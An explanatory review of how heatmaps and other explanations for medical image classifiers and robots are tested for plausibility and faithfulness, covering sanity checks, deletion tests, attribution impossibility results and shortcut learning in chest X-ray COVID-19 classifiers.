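# Explanation-based human oversight of AI in medical image analysis and robotics: what explanations can and cannot certify

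## What an explanation is asked to certify

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read medical images or steer robots make mistakes, so a person often oversees them and can overrule them. In explanation-based oversight, the system gives this overseer both its output and an explanation, which is anything presented as the reason for that output. An explanation might be a coloured overlay on an X-ray, a few similar past cases, a list of named findings, or a sentence or two of reasons. It is meant to help the overseer tell good outputs from bad ones.

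A routine case looks like this. A radiologist opens a chest X-ray on which a classifier, a program that learned to recognise findings from labelled images, has raised a flag for pneumonia. Next to the flag is a heatmap (also called a saliency map), an overlay that colours the regions which some method credits for the output. The warm colours sit over the lower right lung, roughly where a pneumonia could be. She has to accept the flag or reject it, and the map looks sensible. She, or her hospital, might take that sensible-looking map as support for any of five claims:

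- The map shows how the model works: the coloured region really did produce the pneumonia score.
- The model uses no shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease itself, such as a hospital's marker on the film.
- This output is correct: the patient has pneumonia.
- A person who sees the map will catch errors that she would otherwise have missed.
- Showing the map satisfies a legal duty, for instance a duty to make the system transparent to its users.

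Certifying one of these claims means giving the overseer enough evidence to justify relying on it, and each claim needs different evidence. Finding out how the model works requires experiments on the model, such as scrambling its learned weights to see whether the heatmap changes. Ruling out a shortcut requires many images, preferably including some from places where the shortcut is absent. Confirming that the patient has pneumonia requires an independent diagnosis, and finding out whether people catch errors requires a trial with human participants. The legal question depends on what the statute requires. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made an early version of part of this distinction by separating trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. Looking at one heatmap does not provide enough evidence for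 either kind of trust.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and correctness

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a human expert would expect. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what determined the model's output. Correctness is a property of the output rather than the explanation. An output is correct if it is true of the patient or, for a robot, if the action is right for the scene.

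In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized language model researchers for repeatedly conflating plausibility and faithfulness. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), all at the US Food and Drug Administration, make the same distinction for medical devices in *Evaluating Explainability*. They propose scoring plausibility by how much the heatmap overlaps with the region an expert would outline. To score faithfulness, which they call fidelity, they propose disturbing the model or the image and observing how the explanation and output change.

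To certify that an AI's output is correct, someone has to supply the right answer. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses this problem in bone marrow smears. A diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer, requires that at least 10% of the marrow cells be clonal plasma cells, and experienced haematologists disagree about which borderline cells to count. A test accuracy of 94% therefore means 94% agreement with whoever labelled the cells. Chest X-ray research has the same weakness, since some of its labels come from software that mined old radiology reports.

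In practice, an explanation can have one of the three properties and lack another. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found that maps for wrong flags were usually as anatomically plausible as maps for correct ones. The paper's explanation is that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest just as it does when the finding is real. For example, fluid or a collapsed piece of lung can resemble pneumonia on a film, and a heatmap over it will look plausible.

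A faithful map can also look implausible. Lago and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones using patient information in the image background. A map that highlights the background scores badly on plausibility, but it accurately shows what the classifier relies on. A radiologist who dismissed the map as a software glitch would miss the classifier's flaw.

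An output can also be correct because of a shortcut. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists by Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues (2026), describes classifiers for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. Such a classifier is right when it flags a patient who already has a drain, but it lacks its best clue in patients who have not yet been treated.

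An overseer is perhaps worst off with a map that is plausible but unfaithful, because inspection alone cannot distinguish it from a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should have no part in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was accurate would not need the explanation.

### How the explanations are made

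Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, is among the most common ways to compute a heatmap. A convolutional network, a widespread type of image model, turns a picture step by step into a stack of small grids called feature maps or channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each location. Grad-CAM takes the last stack and gives every channel a weight: the average amount by which the score for the class in question would rise if the channel's values rose slightly. It multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the results at each location, and keeps the positive part:

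$$L^{c}_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^{c}_k A^{k}_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha^{c}_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^{c}}{\partial A^{k}_{ij}}$$

Here $y^c$ is the model's score for class $c$ (say, pneumonia), $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of channel $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the overseer never sees the evidence against the finding. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because locations that have them probably belong to other classes.

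The resulting heatmap is coarse. In the convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues trained, an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels is reduced to a grid of 10 by 10, so each cell stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The heatmap looks smooth on the screen because the grid is stretched to cover the X-ray. Networks of this design average each channel over the image and then add up the averages with fixed weights. The map, summed over all locations before ReLU removes the negatives, is therefore exactly proportional to the class score minus a constant. A radiologist who treats the strength of the colours as a second opinion counts the same evidence twice. The location of the evidence, however, could in principle give her information that the score does not.

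LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internals. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random sets of them, runs the model on each altered image, and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the model's score from which patches remain visible. Altered images close to the original count for more in the fit. The patches with the largest weights become the explanation, which holds only for this image and close variations of it. Its inventors acknowledged that if a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", hiding patches will not reveal this, because the tone is present in all of them. A classifier that relied on a hospital's overall film exposure would presumably go undetected for the same reason.

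*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the input's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. These changes depend on the order in which features are revealed, so SHAP averages them over all orders. For example, with invented numbers, the average score is 0.1, region A alone raises it to 0.5, region B alone raises it to 0.3, and both together raise it to 0.9. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.5. B adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its credit is 0.3. The credits add up to 0.8, the difference between the average score and the model's output. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit has this property and two other reasonable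 ones. The exact calculation is rarely feasible, and common approximations assume that features are independent, which is not true of neighbouring regions of a lung.

These methods define importance differently, so they can disagree about the same film. Durak and colleagues warn against resolving the disagreement by choosing the map that fits one's clinical intuition, because that means looking for confirmation instead of auditing.

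Explanations by similar example take two forms that look alike on the screen. A system can make its prediction first and then retrieve similar past cases, which may have played no part in the prediction. Alternatively, it can base the prediction on the comparison itself. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a network of the second kind, ProtoPNet, which stores typical patches from its training images as prototypes. The survey *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) describes how the network scores the similarity of parts of a new image to each prototype and takes a weighted sum of the scores. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of explaining that a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars resemble those in stored sparrow patches. However, the network compares its internal encodings of the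 patches, and a radiologist may not find the same patches alike.

Explanations that use named concepts also depend a good deal on whether the concept is part of the model's calculation. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces TCAV, which probes a model that has already been trained. An analyst collects images that show a concept, such as lung nodules with spiky edges, and others that do not, and finds the direction in the model's internal activations that separates them. The TCAV score is the fraction of images of a class for which shifting the activations slightly in that direction raises the model's score for that class. It describes how the model treats a class such as malignant nodules in general, but does not explain the output for an individual patient. Random sets of images also yield a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat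 the procedure, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds the concepts into the model itself. Its network for knee X-rays first predicts ten clinical features, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, then computes the arthritis grade from those ten values alone. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can correct that value and see how the grade changes. The design did not reduce accuracy on this task, with a root mean square error of 0.418 in the better versions and 0.441 in an ordinary network. It guarantees that the grade is computed from the predicted concepts, but a neural network still predicts those concepts from pixels and can learn shortcuts in doing so.

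Written explanations come from text-generating models, increasingly vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They are the easiest explanations to read but have the weakest tie to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that a text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce plausible explanations, with no guarantee that they are faithful. Durak and colleagues make a similar point about current vision-language models, whose step-by-step reasons may be rationalisations after the fact.

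### How far a plausible map should move the overseer

Whether a plausible map supports the claim that this output is correct depends on how often such maps appear with correct outputs and how often with wrong ones. The ratio of the two shares is the likelihood ratio, and it works as a multiplier:

odds that the flag is correct, after seeing the map = odds before × (share of correct flags with a plausible map ÷ share of wrong flags with a plausible map)

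In an invented example, 40 of 100 flags are correct and 60 are wrong. If 90% of the correct flags and 90% of the wrong ones have a plausible map, then 36 correct and 54 wrong flags look good. The correct share of those 90 is still 40%. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a plausible map gives the radiologist no reason to trust a flag more. If 90% of the correct flags but only 30% of the wrong ones have a plausible map, the ratio is 3. Then 36 correct and 18 wrong flags look good, the odds that such a flag is correct rise from 2:3 to 2:1, and the radiologist can be about 67% confident in it. In this second case, an implausible map would be stronger evidence than a plausible one, because only 4 of the 46 flags that have one are correct.

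This arithmetic does not involve faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better with the highlights than without them, but would learn nothing true about how the system works. Conversely, a perfectly faithful map has a ratio of 1 if the model uses the same regions whether it is right or wrong. A test of faithfulness therefore cannot replace counting the plausible maps among correct and wrong outputs, and somebody has to do that count on cases where the answer is known.

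### What the overseer can do, and how quickly

An overseer can accept the output, reject it, stop the system, or refer the case to someone else. Accepting carries the risk of overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output that the person could have rejected. For example, a radiologist who accepts an AI's incorrect flag makes an error, but it is not overreliance if nothing on the film or in the patient's record would have led a competent radiologist to doubt the flag. Rejecting also carries a risk, because the AI may have correctly flagged a finding that the radiologist overlooked.

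Referral suits close calls. Gitau describes a cell to which a model gives a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being a precursor B-cell, and argues that the model should abstain and pass the cell to an expert. This is feasible in a reading room or a pathology laboratory, where a colleague can still look at the image an hour later. But pathologists work under time pressure, which Gitau counts among the conditions that make people defer to a machine. Explanations can also take up time. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which an elaborate graph-based explanation took participants 140% longer to work through on average, while ordinary heatmaps did not slow them down.

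The operator of a moving robot has much less time and fewer options. If an arm moves at one metre per second and she needs half a second to react, it travels half a metre before she does anything, and further if she first reads why it is moving. She has no time to refer the decision to someone else, and she can reject the motion only by stopping the arm, which is not always safe, for instance when it is holding a load over someone. An explanation can help her most before the motion starts, while she can still veto the plan, or after the robot has stopped and she has to decide whether to let it continue.

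## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the model

An overseer cannot tell by looking at a heatmap whether it faithfully reflects the model, so someone has to test the heatmap method before the overseer relies on it. Some tests damage the model and check whether the map changes. Others damage the image where the map is brightest and check whether the model's score changes.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

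A network stores everything it has learned from its training images in its weights, the numbers that fix how each layer transforms its input. A map that shows what the network learned must therefore change when random numbers replace the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a test. The tester computes a map, randomises the layer nearest the output, computes the map again, and continues layer by layer towards the input until no learned weights remain. In a variant, the tester randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact, to see which layers the map depends on.

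Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Grad-CAM passed, as did the plain gradient, which colours each pixel by how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when none of the learned weights were left. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. An engineer using Guided Backpropagation to find the fault in a broken classifier would see much the same map as for a working one.

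Integrated Gradients is harder to judge. It averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two. In a test photograph of a small bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the signs of the values, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, were already scrambled. The outline survives because the method multiplies by the image, which randomisation does not change. The ribs and lung borders on a chest film would presumably survive in the same way, so the map would still look anatomical.

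An edge detector, which traces sharp changes in brightness without a trained model, produces images strikingly similar to some of these heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues explained why for a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around it are active, and that pattern changes wherever the image has an edge. At least in this simple case, the network's structure is enough to produce a believable outline before any training.

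For the label-randomisation test, the tester shuffles the labels among the training images and trains a second network of the same design until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. This network has memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images. The tester then compares the heatmaps for this network with those for the properly trained one. If a method produces the same map for both, it cannot show anything about how images relate to diagnoses. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence, which a person could easily have accepted.

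A map that stays the same through either test cannot support a claim about what the network learned. A pass shows that the map depends in some way on the weights or the labels. How much change counts as a pass is partly a matter of choice. Among other measures, Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. By SSIM alone, Grad-CAM maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those from the two methods that failed.

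### Chest X-ray heatmaps under the same tests

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the weight test to chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* the following year. They also tested localisation and repeatability. They compared eight heatmap methods on two public collections, one of 10,675 films for pneumothorax and one of 14,863 for pneumonia.

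Localisation tests plausibility, since it compares the heatmap with the area an expert marked. Arun and colleagues scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 if the map ranks every pixel inside the marked area above every pixel outside it. The best method was XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but assigns importance to whole regions. It scored 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia, against 0.404 and 0.596 for networks trained specifically to locate the finding. A fixed picture of where such findings usually lie, which takes no account of the individual film, scored 0.142 and 0.465. Grad-CAM was statistically indistinguishable from that picture for pneumothorax and did worse for pneumonia.

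A method passed the weight test if its maps from the randomised network were less similar to the originals than the maps of two randomly chosen films were to each other. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. The table shows results for five methods, with pneumothorax before the slash and pneumonia after it.

| Method | Locates the finding better than the fixed picture | Passes weight randomisation | Similar maps from two separately trained networks (SSIM above 0.5) |
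|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no / no | no / yes | no / no |
| Integrated Gradients | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |
| XRAI | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes |

XRAI and Grad-CAM have opposite results in the first two columns. A hospital that chose the heatmap method that best matched its radiologists' outlines would have chosen XRAI, even though XRAI's maps changed too little after the network lost everything it had learned.

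The repeatability column is harder to interpret because two networks with the same accuracy may rely on different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues concede that explanations need not agree across models, though they consider some agreement desirable. In practice, a low score means that a clinic that installs a retrained version of its software may see a different map for the same film.

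Guided Backpropagation failed in the original experiments but passed here on both collections. The pass mark may partly explain this. Chest films look alike, so maps of two different patients probably do too, and a map need not change much to fall below that level of similarity. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers another explanation. It found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. In its experiments on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both the ordinary gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, a method has little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything. Failing the test on such photographs is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

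Grad-CAM has the best record on chest films. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) tested weight and label randomisation on the pneumonia films and found that Grad-CAM was the most sensitive to these changes. It is an earlier short paper by the same group as the eight-method comparison.

Researchers have since applied the tests to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how much each patch should draw on the others. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a transformer designed to produce its own heatmap, and randomises its weights layer by layer. The heatmaps changed a great deal. The paper infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test cannot establish this, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

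*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random. In a separate test, it shuffles the image's pixels, on the reasoning that a heatmap should change when the content is gone. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model, would easily pass the shuffling test because shuffling destroys the edges. The experiment is also small, using 32 pet photographs and a single random seed.

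### Deleting what the map highlights

The deletion test changes the image and leaves the network unchanged. The tester ranks the pixels by their heatmap values, blanks out the highest-ranked few per cent, runs the model again, and repeats this until no pixels remain. If the map is faithful, the model's score should fall steeply at the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pneumonia score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 when the top 5% of pixels are removed, but only to 0.8 when a random 5% are. The map has then highlighted pixels that the score depends on. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, which should make the score rise quickly. Testers usually summarise each test by the area under its score curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

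A pass in these tests is more informative than a pass under randomisation, because it links particular regions of a particular image to the score. A fail can mean either that the map is wrong or that the image contains more evidence than the model needs. For example, if both lungs show pneumonia, blanking out one may barely lower the score even though the model was using both.

Blanking out parts of a film may lower the score simply because the network never saw images with black holes in its training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, reviews attempts to avoid this problem. One benchmark removed the highlighted pixels and retrained the network on the altered images, so that the holes were no longer unfamiliar. Several heatmap methods then ranked pixels hardly better than chance. But retraining produces a new network, so the benchmark doesn't directly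 test the one the overseer is using. Other researchers fill the holes with values that fit the rest of the image. For vision transformers, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends using the attention mechanism to make the network ignore the deleted patches, and notes that medical imaging researchers seldom do this yet.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applied a stricter audit to heatmaps from medical vision-language models, using three checks. The first compared how much each map overlapped the true finding with how much it overlapped shifted and random boxes, since a map that highlights the middle of the chest will overlap almost anything. The second compared the maps with radiologists' outlines. The third was a deletion test, which covered 256 patches of each image one at a time to see whether covering the highlighted ones affected the output. Every vision-language model failed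 at least one check, while the ordinary chest X-ray classifiers used as controls passed all three.

Testers can also change an image so slightly that nobody notices. Zhang, Chao and colleagues did this to chest X-rays in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, and experts who tried to pick out the altered films were right less than 44.8% of the time. The team measured the effect on a commercial prototype using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a classifier separates sick from healthy patients. The alterations cut the AUC by 8.6% without changing the heatmap, so the heatmap did not show what had made the predictions worse.

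### A framework from the US Food and Drug Administration

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago and colleagues arrange tests of this kind into a sequence of four criteria. The first is consistency, which means that similar images should get similar explanations, and the next two are plausibility and fidelity. A method that does well on all three is then tested for usefulness by having medical professionals do the task with and without the explanation and checking whether it makes them more accurate or faster. This order saves money because only the last test needs clinicians.

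Lago and colleagues demonstrated the framework on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contain one lesion whose exact position is known because the images are synthetic. The detector had been trained on images of fatty breasts with lesions of 7 mm radius, and they tested it on 5 mm lesions so that it would make some mistakes. They compared two heatmap methods. Eigen CAM finds the dominant pattern in the network's feature maps, whether or not that pattern affects the output. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and measures how much the output degrades.

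To test consistency, Lago and colleagues varied the X-ray dose and rotated the images. The detector's accuracy remained stable, but the similarity between the old and new heatmaps fluctuated noticeably. They conclude that the explanations can behave erratically under subtle changes. This concern is fair for dose, which varies in any clinic, but less convincing for rotation, where their illustration turns the breast by 50 degrees. A convolutional network may well process such an image differently and still find the lesion, in which case a faithful heatmap would have to change.

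Ablation CAM did better than Eigen CAM on both plausibility and fidelity. Part of the fidelity test was to blank out the region that the map rated highest. For Eigen CAM, this left the detector's accuracy largely intact, so the region had not mattered much. When Lago and colleagues randomised layers, both methods would have seemed faithful from accuracy alone, and they recommend considering the change in the map and the change in accuracy together.

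Lago and colleagues test plausibility before fidelity, reasoning that an implausible explanation may offer little insight. But a faithful map of a flawed classifier, such as their example of one that reads patient information in the background, would score badly on plausibility and might never be tested for fidelity. A developer checking whether a classifier relies on shortcuts would do better to test fidelity first. The framework sets no pass marks, so they must be defined and justified for each application.

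### A theorem about attribution scores

All these experiments concern particular methods on particular images. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general limit for a family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The family has two defining properties. A method is complete if its scores for all features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as the training data or a black image:

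$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $f(x)$ is the model's output for this image and $\mu$ is the baseline. A method is linear if each feature gets the score it would get on its own whenever the model just adds up separate contributions from its features.

The theorem concerns a question about the model's behaviour near the image at hand, for instance whether the score would change if a hospital's marker on the film were slightly brighter. It makes two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes in question, as a black image usually does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to bend freely outside that range, which neural networks of reasonable size are. A user then looks at the attribution score and decides whether the model is sensitive to the marker. Let sensitivity be her worst-case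 chance of detecting a model that is, and specificity her worst-case chance of clearing a model that is not. However she uses the score,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 50% on both, so no rule based on the score guarantees anything better than guessing.

A single feature is enough to see why. Let the marker's brightness run from 0 to 1, with 0.8 on this film and a black baseline at 0. With only one feature, completeness fixes its score as $f(0.8) - f(0)$. Here are three invented models:

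| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Model A's output does not depend on the marker, and its attribution score is zero. Model B's output changes sharply with small changes to the marker, yet its score is also zero. Model C behaves exactly like A near this film, but its score is 0.4. C's score correctly gives the difference between this marker and a black one, but the user had a different question. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any attribution score, some model in the class has both.

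This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more informative for real networks than for the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ordinary networks on small images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, and tried to predict from the scores which pixels the output was sensitive to. Predictions from SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient and LIME were all close to guessing, although the theorem does not cover the last two. The experiments tested single pixels, whereas radiologists think in regions, but the proof also covers groups of features. It does not cover Grad-CAM, whose map does not add up to the model's output because it discards negative values.

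In a related impossibility result, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features one at a time fails even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while scoring whole groups can succeed. This is directly relevant to X-rays, where neighbouring pixels in a lung are heavily correlated.

The theorem still allows a tester to check directly whether a marker affects the model's output. The tester varies the marker's pixels at random, runs the model on each version, and checks whether the output ever changes by more than a set amount. This test never labels an insensitive model as sensitive. If there is a limit on how abruptly the output can change, the probability of detecting a sensitive model approaches certainty as the number of runs increases. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a marker of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs detect a 1% change in output with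 over 90% probability. With the same settings, their formula requires only five runs for a single pixel. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the tester has to know where to look and cannot search a whole film for an unsuspected shortcut.

### What a pass leaves open

A map meant to show what the network learned must pass the weight randomisation test, but it is easy to invent a useless method that also passes. For example, a program could seed a random-number generator with the network's weights and use the output to colour the pixels. Any change in the weights would produce an entirely new map, so the method would pass both weight and label randomisation. A deletion test would show that its maps are uninformative about the model.

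A heatmap can pass both the weight and deletion tests even when the model's answer is wrong. Suppose a classifier mistakes a collapsed piece of lung for pneumonia, and the heatmap marks that piece. Blanking it out lowers the pneumonia score, so the map passes the deletion test even though the patient does not have pneumonia. A tester can run both tests without knowing the patient's diagnosis, so their results cannot certify that the flag is correct. To study whether maps differ between correct and wrong flags, Chapagai and colleagues needed films with known labels. The tests can also fail to reveal a shortcut if the map faithfully marks a region that contains both the disease and the shortcut.

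Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that explanations added to an opaque model after training can never be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself. But a heatmap can leave out most of the model's calculation and still be right about which region mattered. Their practical proposal, which does not depend on this argument, is for domain experts to verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without claiming to explain how the system arrived at them.

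## Finding shortcuts in chest X-ray classifiers

A hospital that buys a classifier wants to know whether it relies on signs of disease or on a shortcut. That question is about the model as a whole, so a radiologist can't easily judge it from one film and one heatmap. A developer or an auditor can judge it better because she has thousands of films, usually knows where they came from, and can alter a film and run the model again.

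### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

Zech and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning about shortcuts in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on films from two US institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from both places together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone.

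The joint figure can exceed both of the others because the AUC measures the chance that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. In many such pairs, the patients come from different hospitals. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital, a network that recognises the hospital will get most of those pairs right. Ranking every film only by its hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. At Indiana University, which had supplied no training films, the network's AUC was 0.815.

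Networks trained at a single hospital often did worse elsewhere too. One trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 to 0.717 on NIH films. But in two of the paper's five comparisons, the drop was not statistically significant.

### How the COVID-19 data joined disease to source

In 2020, many research groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) investigated why they did so well. Several groups had taken positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any systematic difference between the sources also predicted the diagnosis. Because the groups had mostly published instructions instead of trained networks, the team built a representative network and audited hundreds of variations on it, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning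 models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

The team's main training collection combined 112,120 NIH films, all negative, with 408 films from a public GitHub repository, of which 312 were positive. Volunteers had gathered the GitHub films from journal figures and other web pages. A program that only recognised which films came from the repository would reach an AUC above 0.999 on this collection. Their network reached 0.992 on films it had not seen.

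DeGrave and colleagues then tested it on a collection from the Valencia region of Spain, where its AUC fell to 0.76. The network had lost about half of its advantage over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. They had expected the Valencia collection to be safer for training because its positive and negative films came from one region and were published by one research team. But when they trained a network on it, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on the NIH and web films. The Valencia negatives came from a single hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals and were taken in a different period.

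Such a drop could have causes other than a shortcut. Complex networks might be more prone to these drops, but simpler models did no better on outside data. The labels might also have meant different things in the two datasets. Films in journal articles tend to show visible disease, whereas most Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look clear. DeGrave and colleagues therefore retrained the network, counting a Valencia film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Its performance still fell from 0.973 to 0.74.

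### What the heatmaps and generated films suggested

A fall in performance suggests a shortcut but does not identify it. To look for candidates, DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that compares the film with many reference films instead of one blank image. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs. Many highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show left or right, which differed in style between the sources. Others highlighted arrows and other annotations found only in the web films, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely check these areas for COVID-19, but their appearance depends on how the patient stood and the direction of the X-ray beam.

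Maps that highlight these areas are implausible, but they may still be faithful. To check, DeGrave and colleagues ran a deletion test on 100 negative films, replacing the 10% of pixels that the maps rated most important with pixels from an average positive film. This changed the output more than replacing the same number of random pixels.

They also generated counterfactual films, altered to look as if they belonged to the opposite class. One network learned to turn negative films into positive-looking ones, a second learned the reverse, and two more learned to tell the altered films from real ones. Training also penalised alterations that the opposite network could not undo, which helps keep the rest of the film unchanged. The first two networks made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations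 and changed the brightness of the image borders.

When the team tested the classifiers on the altered films, the AUC fell from above 0.99 to 0.14 or lower, so the classifiers mostly ranked the films in the wrong order. DeGrave told Physics World that the classifiers must have used the features that the generators changed. However, the generators changed lungs, markers and borders together, so we cannot tell from this result whether the classifiers relied on shortcuts, signs of disease or both.

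### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

To isolate a feature's effect, the auditor has to change that feature and nothing else. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative film. The negative film's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive film's fell from over 99.99% to about 99%, so its other features were still enough for a confident positive prediction.

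Pasting part of one film into another might change the network's output wherever the patch lands, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative film's output more than swapping the marker did, and none lowered the positive film's output as much.

The team also used the heatmaps to find a less obvious shortcut. The maps highlighted the shoulders on positive films, where they tended to reach the top of the image, but not on negative films, where they were slightly lower. The team guessed that the network was relying on the presence of shoulders in the top corners. When they copied the shoulders of a negative film into those corners, the predicted probability that the film was positive rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%. The film would still be classified as negative, so the patient's position affected the output on this film but not the classification.

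These examples come from a few X-rays. They show that a marker or a patient's posture can greatly change the classifier's output, but not how often this happens across a hospital.

### Shortcuts that work at the next hospital too

Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there, and some keep working. In the Valencia collection, 58% of the COVID-19-positive films but only 5% of the negative ones were anteroposterior, meaning the X-ray beam entered from the front. A classifier could become much more accurate by recognising this view, and the same shortcut would help it at any hospital where patients with COVID-19 had such films more often than other patients did.

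DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise the X-ray view and the patient's sex, and on outside collections these networks reached AUCs of at least 0.94 for view and 0.98 for sex. If more men than women test positive at both the training hospital and the outside hospital, a COVID-19 classifier could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their COVID-19 classifiers' performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts that also work at other hospitals.

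### Explanations for someone who suspects nothing

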